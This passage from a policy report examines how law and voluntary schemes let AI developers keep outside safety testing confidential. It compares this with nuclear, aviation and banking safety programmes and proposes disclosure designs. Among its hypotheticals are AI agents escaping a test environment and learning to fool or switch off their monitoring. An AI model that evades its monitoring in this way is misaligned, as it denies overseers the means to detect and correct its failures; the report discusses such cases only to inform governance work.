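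The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a convenient way to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. For each model, they must send the AI Office a report that explains why they chose their evaluators, or why they used none, and includes any evaluators' reports they can share without breaching confidentiality. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. A signatory could therefore hide its evaluator's name from the public but not from the AI Office.

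A developer that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, has to find another way to show that it complies. It may not have used an outside evaluator, but if it used one for adversarial testing, it can't lawfully conceal this from the AI Office if the office asks for the documents.

In Britain, testing by UK AISI is voluntary, so developers can refuse it. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, which Fladgate called a first for a major model. Outsiders know this because Anthropic disclosed it. People who want mandatory testing criticized the decision, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended giving UK AISI a basis in law.

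### Asking the government for the results

A journalist can use a public-records law to request a government tester's findings. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies such as CAISI, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a company. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, when it ruled that the company doesn't need to prove that publication would do it substantial harm. Information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

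This protects the documents a developer hands over, such as a description of how it trained a model. The agency's own test results are less clearly protected, because the government produced them instead of obtaining them from the developer. They might still reveal confidential information about the model, and CAISI could argue that publishing them would help attackers. If it ran the tests in a classified setting, the national security exemption would probably cover the results too.

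Suppose a journalist asks only whether CAISI tested Corvane's latest model. Before the launch, Corvane can say that an answer would reveal an unreleased product to its rivals. That argument is much weaker once the model is on sale, although an agency can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that it holds any records. So a developer that wants permanent secrecy can't safely rely on commercial confidentiality alone.

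Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers UK AISI, which is part of a government department. The Act protects information that companies supply in confidence and information whose release would harm their commercial interests, but officials must also weigh the public interest when they rely on the commercial exemption. In California, the reports of safety incidents and internal risk that developers submit under SB 53 are exempt outright from the state's public-records law.

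None of these laws normally applies to a private body. A journalist can't use them to get an unpublished report from METR, the 2025 agreement from the Frontier Model Forum, or a list of members from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If such a body sends documents to an agency, the laws may cover the agency's copies, which gives members worried about disclosure a reason to limit the body's contact with the government.

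Legislators have stronger powers than journalists to obtain information. The exemptions in the American act don't entitle agencies to withhold information from Congress, and its committees can subpoena private organisations. Kelsey Piper suggested they do this to get METR's full report on Anthropic. Congressional subpoenas may soon become more common. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the Democrats won both chambers in November, Senator Ed Markey suggested they would issue a great many.

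### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has been considering the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would set national rules for most of these questions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with support from both parties. OpenAI backed the plan for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

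The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that it was still unclear what the incoming majority would do about AI.

The requirements increase with the size of the developer. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each model it releases, including the extent to which it used a third party to assess the model. The wording is close to California's, but the requirement would apply to smaller companies too. The report still wouldn't have to name the third party. A developer that has to supply a model confidentially for security reasons could delay the public report, but would have to send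 it immediately to a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce.

Companies with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need an annual independent audit. The lead auditor would sign the report, which would list the people involved and describe any conflicts of interest. The company would have to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and could redact it only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, security and public safety. An audit firm's name seems unlikely to qualify for redaction.

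The strictest rules are for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed evaluator. The IVO would judge whether the company was adequately controlling catastrophic risks, including risks from models used only internally. It would report at least every six months and could see unredacted records. If the company significantly limited the IVO's access, the IVO would have to disclose this in its report.

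An IVO would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so Corvane couldn't read a damning draft and leave before the government found out. It could redact the public version, but that version would have to describe and explain the redactions. If federal or participating state officials thought Corvane had removed too much, they could ask the under secretary to compare the public version with the full one. These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, which didn't let them independently tell readers about any redactions.

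The developer would still choose its IVO, though, so it could replace a strict one with a more lenient one when the contract ended. The government could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or approved models that turned out not to be safe enough. But the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO could therefore lose its licence and reputation, but would not have to pay victims damages.

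The bill would keep some information from the public permanently. IVO reports and supporting materials that reach the under secretary would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist couldn't use the Act to obtain the unredacted versions. The exemption doesn't clearly extend to the annual audits, which a different section covers. That section is also unclear about what the government would receive. One provision has the developer send the under secretary a redacted copy of the audit report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions.

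The under secretary would also report to Congress and the President every year on serious safety incidents, combining them into totals and leaving out company names. But the same official would publish a list of large frontier developers. If the list had only six names and the totals included one theft of a model, readers could start guessing whose model was stolen.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The public wouldn't lose much information about outside testers, because the federal requirements are at least as demanding as California's. But states couldn't easily close a loophole with a stricter rule, such as one requiring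 developers to disclose every test they abandoned.

### What the White House accord asks

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for each signatory to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Its reported terms don't require a company to name the auditor or publish the findings, so a signatory could keep both secret without breaking its promise.

A company would still have to be truthful about anything it chose to announce. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised an audit it never had, even though the accord itself isn't binding. That power is of little use if the company says nothing.

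The table assumes that the developer is large enough for the rules to apply.

| Law, bill or pledge | Could it hide outside testing from the public? | Could it hide it from the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not if outsiders helped assess a model it releases, but probably their names | The state learns little more than the public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
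| Illinois's SB 315 | Not that it has to have audits, but possibly other tests | Not easily, for a required audit |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not adversarial testing, if the AI Office asks |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Yes, for the most part | No, for the evaluations that the code requires |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | Not the required audits, but possibly the names of other testers | Not the required audits |
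| White House accord | Yes | Yes, under the reported terms |

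## What do confidential safety programmes in other industries show?

The law largely allows AI developers to keep outside testing confidential. Nuclear operators, pilots and banks have used similarly confidential safety programmes for decades, though each programme keeps different information private. American nuclear plants publicly belong to a body that inspects them but doesn't publish its ratings. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. Banks can warn each other about cyberattacks without saying which bank was attacked.

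### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By December the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. The utilities feared that an accident at any one company could ruin them all. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since, so no company can join secretly or leave unnoticed.

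In May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a chapter in which INPO describes its own work. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. Each plant gets either a full review or a smaller visit roughly every two years.

A full review takes a team of about 18 to 25 people. Some work for INPO permanently, some are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and others come from another plant for a single visit. They watch maintenance and engineering work, check how the plant controls radiation, and put the operators through simulated emergencies. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

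The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. It often adds subjective comments, which INPO describes as frequently intuitive, about problems that haven't yet affected the plant's performance. For example, an inspector might say that the night shift seems reluctant to question its supervisor. Few inspectors would put a hunch like that in a public report, which is one of the better arguments for keeping the reviews private.

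### Who sees the grades

A utility may not pass its INPO report to outsiders or use INPO's information to gain a competitive advantage. INPO expects members to avoid bringing its documents into lawsuits. But the chief executives of the other utilities learn each utility's grade.

Around 2010, when there were 26 member utilities, INPO's president took their chief executives into a private room at an annual conference and revealed every site's grade. About 40% of the 66 sites got a 1, another 40 to 50% got a 2, and 10 to 15% (roughly seven to ten sites) got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot to people who ran similar plants and could judge the explanation. At the larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

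INPO can't fine anyone. If a member ignores it, INPO's chief executive can go to the member's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO can eventually suspend the membership. Suspension would be serious because of insurance. Members that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, have told INPO to give the insurer copies of their evaluations. According to slides hosted by CSIS, a think tank, a plant's premium and coverage depend on its rating. The insurer has also required any operator that left INPO to show that it had equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 none had tried.

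Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is bloated and obsessed with paperwork, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He adds that the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, makes the plants insure each other. Utilities could therefore lose money, as well as reputation, if another utility runs its reactors badly.

Utilities have more reason to follow INPO's advice because the NRC can order a plant to shut down. The NRC receives some of INPO's operating data and can observe evaluations if the member utility agrees. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility to report the breach, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility doesn't. Some members of Congress worried that the NRC might rely on INPO instead of doing its own work. GAO, the audit office of Congress, looked into this in 1991 and found that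 the NRC had access to INPO's evaluation reports, but saw no evidence that the NRC used them in place of its own inspections.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, private and official pressure worked together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections and meetings, but the problems continued until the NRC ordered a shutdown in 1987. When the utility submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO gained a lot of authority from this episode. But private pressure alone had failed for more than two years, and people living near the plant had no access to INPO's warnings during that time.

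INPO has also used confidentiality to protect the regulator, the NRC, from public pressure. In one memo, INPO defended secrecy on the grounds that people might otherwise press the NRC to act on INPO's findings. Citizens' groups later obtained INPO's reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire and said they revealed many problems that the licensing process hadn't addressed. Candid inspections have some value, but people deciding whether to oppose a reactor's licence have a good claim to know what the inspectors found.

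### Did INPO make plants safer?

According to the CSIS slides, automatic emergency shutdowns at American plants fell from seven a year per plant in the 1980s to zero about 30 years later, and output rose from 63% to 91% of the maximum. Emergency shutdowns put a lot of stress on equipment, so having fewer of them is a reasonable sign of greater safety.

The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 100 reactors running for 45 years gives 4,500 reactor-years. Suppose that without INPO the chance of a meltdown would have been 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The expected number of meltdowns would be 0.45, and the chance of having none would be

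e^(−0.45) = 0.64, or 64%.

If INPO had made plants five times safer, the expected number would be 0.09 and the chance of none would be 91%. That is only about 1.4 times the chance of a clean record if INPO had made no difference.

Rees considered INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known scholarly account of it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every operator joined, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare them with. Many companies stayed out of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and without them for comparison King and Lenox could not have shown that the programme was doing badly.

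The NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and the risk of unplanned outages fell substantially afterwards. Changes in ownership may also have mattered, because about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies when states opened their electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with others over time and found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected several problems in the data and methods of this line of research and found much smaller and less significant effects.

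Self-interest may also have led plants to avoid emergency shutdowns, regardless of INPO's views. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million.

INPO's own success stories are also hard to interpret. In 2016 it noticed that operators were making more basic mistakes. Over the next two years it sent teams to more than 20 sites, chosen because they were contributing to the trend. INPO credits these visits and an industry-wide warning with a lasting improvement. Some of those sites would probably have improved anyway, because a site that has just had an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next.

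INPO probably helped make nuclear plants safer, since its inspectors found real problems and the industry's chief executives had strong reasons to fix them. But nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from keeping the grades secret. The secrecy also makes it hard for independent researchers to check whether plants with poor grades later have more trouble.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

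On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early because the crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. It hit a mountain and everyone on board died. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

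The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976 to fill this gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, agreed to pay for it but asked NASA to run it, because pilots were more likely to admit mistakes to an agency that couldn't punish them.

A pilot who misreads an altitude, for example, sends NASA a description of what happened and contact details. An analyst with aviation experience reads it and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the pilot and returns the slip with the pilot's name, which the pilot can keep as proof of having reported. The most useful reports go into a public database. If a report suggests a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the organisation responsible for fixing it.

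Participation starts as confidential and becomes anonymous, because NASA needs to know who the pilot is only until it has asked its questions.

Pilots also get limited protection from punishment. The FAA can't discipline them on the basis of their reports, except for information about accidents and certain criminal offences, according to GAJSC (2026), an American committee on the safety of private and business flying. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, for instance from an air traffic controller, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days, broke the rule by accident and had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't apply if the episode shows that the pilot isn't competent to fly.

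These exceptions make the bargain easier to defend. A careless pilot can't keep avoiding punishment by filing reports, and nobody can use a report to hide a crime. But an honest pilot who makes a mistake has a good reason to report it quickly, even if nobody else noticed.

### Why the number of reports isn't an accident rate

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of that month's reports, and mechanics sent 3%. The two groups differ in size and in how readily they report, so this gap doesn't mean that pilots make far more mistakes.

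NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that reports may describe hazards as well as unsafe events, so some reports are about flights on which nothing went wrong. Several people can also report the same event. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency doesn't verify what people send in.

The biggest problem is that nobody knows what share of mistakes people report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors one year and report 20% of them, or 200. The next year they make 800 errors and report 30%, or 240. Reports have risen by 20% even though errors have fallen by 20%.

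In a separate reporting programme for charter and business aviation, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that flying might have become safer, that winter weather and holiday traffic might have raised the earlier figures, or that members might simply have been reporting less. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concluded that the data could point to where risk was concentrated but couldn't yet measure how much the risk had changed.

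The number of accidents ASRS has prevented is therefore difficult to estimate, and NASA accepts that it is "unknowable". NASA reports more than 8,150 alerts. It also says that ASRS contributed to the collision-avoidance system in airliners and to a 1981 rule that bans crews from chatting during critical parts of a flight. These are plausible examples of reports leading to changes.

The long-term accident figures are less helpful. American airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and about four or five by 1991, while flying at least ten times as much. But ASRS existed for less than half of that period, and aircraft, navigation and training were improving throughout. After the TWA crash, the FAA also made large airliners carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to hit the ground. That device would have reduced crashes of this type even without ASRS.

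### Banks that share warnings

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) began in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged industries to exchange warnings about attacks on critical infrastructure. It now has thousands of members, including banks, insurers and payment companies.

Suppose a bank discovers that criminals have sent its staff an email with a malicious attachment. It can submit a warning, with or without its name, that contains the attachment's digital fingerprint, the address of the server the malware contacts and a description of the email. Other members can then search their own systems for the fingerprint and block the server without needing to know which bank the criminals attacked first.

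The sender also attaches a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use worldwide. A red warning is only for the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting. Recipients can share an amber warning with colleagues and clients who need it, unless the sender adds a stricter mark that limits it to the recipient's organisation. They can share a green warning with the wider security community but can't publish it, and they can share a clear one with anybody.

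The labels control who may see a warning, not whether it names its source. A bank could put its name on a warning labelled red or leave its name off one labelled clear. The labels have no legal force of their own, so the system depends on members trusting each other to respect them.

FS-ISAC doesn't publish a count of warnings from each member, so little is known publicly about how evenly members contribute. The largest banks are likely to supply far more than their share, because they have big security teams and criminals attack them constantly. A small credit union that buys its security from a contractor may have nothing new to report for years. But the credit union still pays dues, and the large banks lose very little by letting it read their warnings, so the imbalance is less unfair than it looks.

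The concern is members that discover new attacks and don't report them. Leaving names off reports makes these members harder to spot, but it may also encourage a bank to report an attack it would be embarrassed to admit to. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Of the three programmes, FS-ISAC has the weakest public evidence that it made its industry safer. A bank that blocks a server after reading a warning has probably avoided some harm, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. Counting attacks doesn't help much, because criminals change their methods and banks notice more attacks when they share more information. Members also tend to have better security than firms that never joined, so even if they lost less money to hackers, sharing might not be the reason. Any improvement over time could also be due to bank supervisors' demands or better security software.

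### How AI compares

The three programmes worked under different conditions, and frontier AI shares only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear plants (INPO) | Aviation (ASRS) | Banks (FS-ISAC) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number taking part | 22 members | Often over 10,000 individual reports a month | Thousands of firms | A handful of developers |
| Harm from another firm's accident | Large, through insurance and public reaction | Large, if passengers become afraid to fly | Moderate, because criminals reuse their methods | Uncertain |
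| Regulator in the background | Licenses plants and can close them | Can fine pilots and suspend licences | Inspects banks and sets security rules | Mostly requires disclosure |
| Agreed standards | Detailed | Detailed | Common labels and technical formats | Few |
| Rivalry over the information | Low | Low | Low for attack warnings | High for much of it |

The small number of developers would help with an approach like INPO's, since five chief executives can meet more easily than 26. But it would make confidentiality harder to protect under an approach like NASA's, because a report about a swarm of agents escaping a test environment could come from only a few companies. The report might reveal the employer even if the employee who filed it stayed hidden among hundreds of colleagues.

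It is also unclear whether AI developers would suffer from each other's accidents the way utilities do. A catastrophe would probably lead to strict rules for all of them. But if one of Corvane's models deletes a hospital's records, the hospital can switch to Pellam, and Pellam might end up better off. AI developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' mutual insurer, so they don't pay when a competitor has an accident.

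In June 2026, the American government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, showing that it could take models off the market. But frontier developers don't need a licence comparable to a nuclear operator's, and a private body would find it harder to frighten a developer with what the regulator might do.

INPO's inspectors compare each plant with written objectives that the industry helped to draft, covering 15 areas. By contrast, experts still disagree about how to test whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators might give the same developer a 2 and a 4, so a grade from 1 to 5 would look more precise than it is.

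The biggest difference between utilities and AI developers is probably that AI developers compete on the information they would be sharing. A utility loses little by explaining how it maintains its pumps, because most of its customers can't buy power from the plant it is helping. Some American utilities now compete, but INPO says they still share safety information. An AI developer's methods are much more closely tied to the product it sells, as McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions made clear.

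### The case for copying them

Some AI safety information resembles what banks exchange, such as the jailbreaks that members of the Frontier Model Forum share. Recipients would lose almost nothing if the name of the developer that found a jailbreak were left off, since they need only the jailbreak itself.

Near misses may be an even better fit. In 1974 an airline knew about a deadly misunderstanding and told only its own pilots. A developer might discover that its agents had learned to fool a common type of monitoring, fix the problem and tell only its own engineers, while another company's agents were learning to fool the same type of monitoring. If the developer kept quiet only because it feared bad publicity, a confidential channel might be enough to persuade it to share what it had found.

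INPO's example also suggests that safety results can have consequences without being published. Its grades affect what a plant pays for insurance and what other chief executives think of the person who runs it. But the grades reach everyone who can apply pressure, so the example supports sharing results with those people rather than restricting access as much as possible.

### The case against

INPO's example does not support secret membership. It is public knowledge that all the operators belong, so the public doesn't have to wonder which of them have left, and the worst operator can't avoid inspection by staying out. A voluntary AI body that some developers didn't join would lack these advantages, even if it copied everything else about INPO.

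INPO may soon lose it too. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several nuclear startups, many with founders from the technology industry, were hesitating to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of these companies aren't running commercial plants yet, so they may well join later, especially if their insurers insist. But AI developers would probably behave more like these startups than like utilities just after a reactor meltdown.

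A regulator can also rely too much on a confidential body. The chair of the NRC told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has justified plans for fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is very strong. He may be right, since he knows far more about INPO's work than outsiders do. But the public can't check INPO's grades, and would have fewer official inspection reports to read under his plans.

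INPO and ASRS keep some information confidential in industries where outsiders can already see a great deal. The NRC publishes its inspection reports and the reports that operators must file after certain events. Plane crashes are hard to hide, and investigators publish what caused them. In AI, outsiders have no comparable record, so a confidential body could end up holding most of the evidence that exists.

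## Which governance designs could handle confidential participants?

METR's early-2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI makes a good baseline because METR has been unusually frank about how much secrecy it allowed. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its non-public information. A fifth developer could therefore have read its private report and left without readers knowing.

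METR told readers about a participant's redactions or anonymisation only when METR thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. It also omitted a few unflattering claims that it didn't consider solid or relevant enough to insist on. METR says it let participants withdraw without public notice partly to keep good working relationships with developers, and it wants clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

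A body that accepts confidential participants could improve on this in several ways. Some would give the public more information, while others would limit disclosure to officials or delay it for everyone.

### Publish the invitations and the exits

The simplest fix is for the body to announce which developers it has invited, and later which of them refused, finished or left. Similarly, since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, which makes it harder for disappointing results to go unreported.

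The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for transparency about evaluators' access and the broader terms of each evaluation. With that transparency, readers would at least learn that participants could leave without announcing it, though not necessarily which ones had done so.

Publishing everything adds credibility because readers can see which companies are missing and when any left. It also makes free-riding harder, since a company that refuses to join can't pretend to be a secret member. The effect on joining depends on whether anyone punishes refusals. If customers and politicians don't care, Corvane will decline and wait for people to forget.

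A company may also leave because its engineers are busy or its lawyers dislike the contract, and readers will suspect the company anyway. The body could reduce this problem by letting developers leave without public notice until testing starts, publishing the list of participants that day, and announcing every exit after that. Readers can learn very little from an early exit, because nobody has any results yet. This design hides refusals, so it does less to reduce free-riding, but for a voluntary body it seems better than exposing every company that declines to join.

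### Publish only the number

The abstract of *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications to NIST's first ARIA test, but does not name the organisations. One of the test scenarios was about meal planning, so most readers would have had little need for the names, but they would need them more if a test measured whether applications help with biological weapons.

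If the body publishes both how many developers started and how many finished, readers can tell whether any left. Companies with good results also have a reason to name themselves, which weakens the anonymity of the rest. Suppose readers know of eight developers that the body might have invited, and the body announces that six started and five finished. Each of the eight has a one in eight chance of being the one that left. If the five that finished all say so, the chance rises to one in three for each of the remaining three, even though the body never invited two of them.

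The body could forbid participants to name themselves, but a developer like Pellam, which has good safeguards and wants credit for them, would then have less reason to join. Publishing only the number of participants also allows the most free-riding, because any developer can hint that it is one of the six.

### Code-named results

UK AISI identified models by colour in 2024, while METR's pilot named the companies but let them anonymise particular facts. A body that used code names throughout would give each developer one at the start and publish all its results under those names.

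The important rule is that results stay in the report even if the developer leaves. Corvane could withdraw from future rounds, but the report would still show that "Developer C" lost its safeguards in twenty minutes. Without this rule, using code names is no more credible than letting developers leave silently. Keeping the results gives readers an accurate picture of the group, which they need for claims about the industry.

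The body also has to decide whether to reuse the labels each year. If Developer C keeps its label, readers can see next year whether it fixed the problem, but they also get more clues to its identity. If each report lets them rule out half the remaining candidates, six candidates become three after one report and one or two after the next. New labels every year protect the developer better. The body could then report separately that the company with the twenty-minute result had repaired its safeguards, without otherwise linking the two reports.

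Code names probably make developers more willing to join, since the only risk is that someone guesses who they are. They don't reduce free-riding, because customers can't reward a company they can't identify, and members can't tell which others contribute unless the body tells them.

### Names held by a trustee

A body could publish code-named results immediately and give the names to a trustee, who would release them on a set date or after a serious incident. Other fields have similar arrangements. For example, Callisto, an American service for survivors of sexual assault, keeps a survivor's entry sealed until someone else names the same attacker.

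Readers need to know that nobody has edited the list in the meantime. The body can show this by publishing a fingerprint, or hash, of the list on the first day. This is a short code computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file. But with so few frontier developers, a plain fingerprint would reveal the list. If eight developers could be on it, there are only 2⁸ = 256 possible lists, so anyone could compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. The body can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint.

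The choice of trigger makes a big difference to joining. In the earlier calculation, Corvane gained 0.6 by joining in secret, had a 30% chance of a bad result, and would lose 20 if that result became public under its name. If the trustee always releases the names eventually and Corvane then loses an amount D, it gains

0.6 − 0.30 × D,

so it joins only if D is below 2. The delay would have to remove nine tenths of the damage. But if the trustee releases the name only after a serious incident, and the chance of one is 5%, Corvane gains

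0.6 − 0.30 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.3,

and it still joins. At 10% it would be indifferent.

Unlike permanent secrecy, an incident trigger also gives Corvane a strong reason to fix its safeguards, since an incident would reveal that it had known about the weakness. Defining an incident is difficult, because Corvane's lawyers will argue that whatever happened doesn't count. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, lists some of the questions governments would have to settle, such as how much damage is enough and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it. A trustee would need the contract to answer these questions before anything went wrong.

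A trustee would do less to prevent free-riding, because developers who aren't participating could still claim to be on the sealed list. Publishing the list on a fixed date would eventually expose them.

### Tell the regulator everything and the public a summary

This design has the most support in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors give full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summarised or redacted version. The FRONTIER Act, still before Congress, would do something similar. Illinois has already passed a law that, from January 2028, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

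A summary is only useful if readers can tell how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so Brundage and colleagues want each report to state one of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings expire when the facts behind them change, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

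Thurnherr sorts the information held by the British and American institutes into three groups. She says the institutes should share low-risk material, such as testing standards, with institutes in other countries by default. They should decide case by case whether to share test results for released models. By default, they should keep results for unreleased models and detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers out of the international network, though they might share them with a close ally. She warns that if the institutes share too much, companies may stop giving them information. Most good reasons for secrecy end when a model is released, so it is useful that her scheme treats the same test result differently before and after release.

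In June 2025, METR published a preliminary write-up on disclosure, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* An automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, lists government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible recipients of disclosures. According to the summary, METR also acknowledged that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

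If the scheme is voluntary, telling the regulator everything may deter the developers that most need testing. Aviation avoided this problem by sending pilots' reports to an agency that couldn't punish them, and an AI body could send its results to an institute without enforcement powers. If the scheme is compulsory, developers have to join, and free-riding is much harder because the regulator can see what each one contributes. The public still has to trust that the regulator reads the reports and acts on them.

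### Confidential incident reports

Testing bodies also need to hear about failures that happen outside tests, and aviation's incident-reporting system is the obvious model. For example, a developer whose agents had learned to switch off their monitoring would report this under its own name to a neutral office. An analyst there would question the developer's engineers, and the office would send other developers a description of the failure and a way to check for it, without identifying the one that reported it.

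Like a pilot, the developer would need limited protection from punishment. The office could grant this protection only if the developer fixes the reported problem within, say, 60 days.

With so few developers, the office would also have to remove dates, product names and unusual details of the company's internal systems. It could send the technical warning to members straight away and save the account of the incident for an annual report. To discourage free-riding, it could publish how many members had reported anything. A statement such as "Two of six members reported no incidents this year" would prompt awkward questions at the next meeting without identifying anyone.

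### Join only if enough rivals do

Some developers may be willing to join a testing body but not to be the first to join. The body can let them sign pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed. Treaties often work this way. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

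A trustee would collect AI developers' pledges in secret. Once it had enough, it would publish the names, and everyone's obligations would begin on the same day. If it didn't have enough by a deadline, it would destroy the pledges, and nobody would learn who had signed.

In the earlier example of shared safety findings, nobody gained unless at least four developers contributed. With a threshold of four, a developer can sign without risking a loss. As with Kyoto, the threshold could also require particular members. Pellam may not care that four small companies have signed if its biggest rival hasn't.

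This design is better for credibility than most forms of secrecy because the secrecy ends when the scheme starts. It doesn't help with a developer that fears its own results, since Corvane's safeguards are just as weak however many rivals have joined. It also allows free-riding, because once four developers have signed, the fifth can stay out and hope to pick up what leaks. Requiring all five to sign would prevent that, but then any one of them could block the scheme by refusing.

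Pledges that depend on rivals' actions also create an antitrust risk, because they look more like an agreement between competitors than separate contracts with an auditor would.

### A referee for redactions

METR's new terms at Anthropic let it object to a redaction in public, but there is no referee to settle the dispute. With a referee, the developer would mark each passage it wanted to remove and give a reason, and the evaluator would accept or object. The referee would read the disputed passages in private and decide within, say, ten days. Similarly, in lawsuits over government records, judges sometimes examine a document privately before deciding whether the government may withhold it. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar job to a Commerce Department official.

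A referee would help an evaluator that depends on developers for access. METR admitted that it had a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions in its pilot. If objections routinely went to a referee, raising one would seem less hostile.

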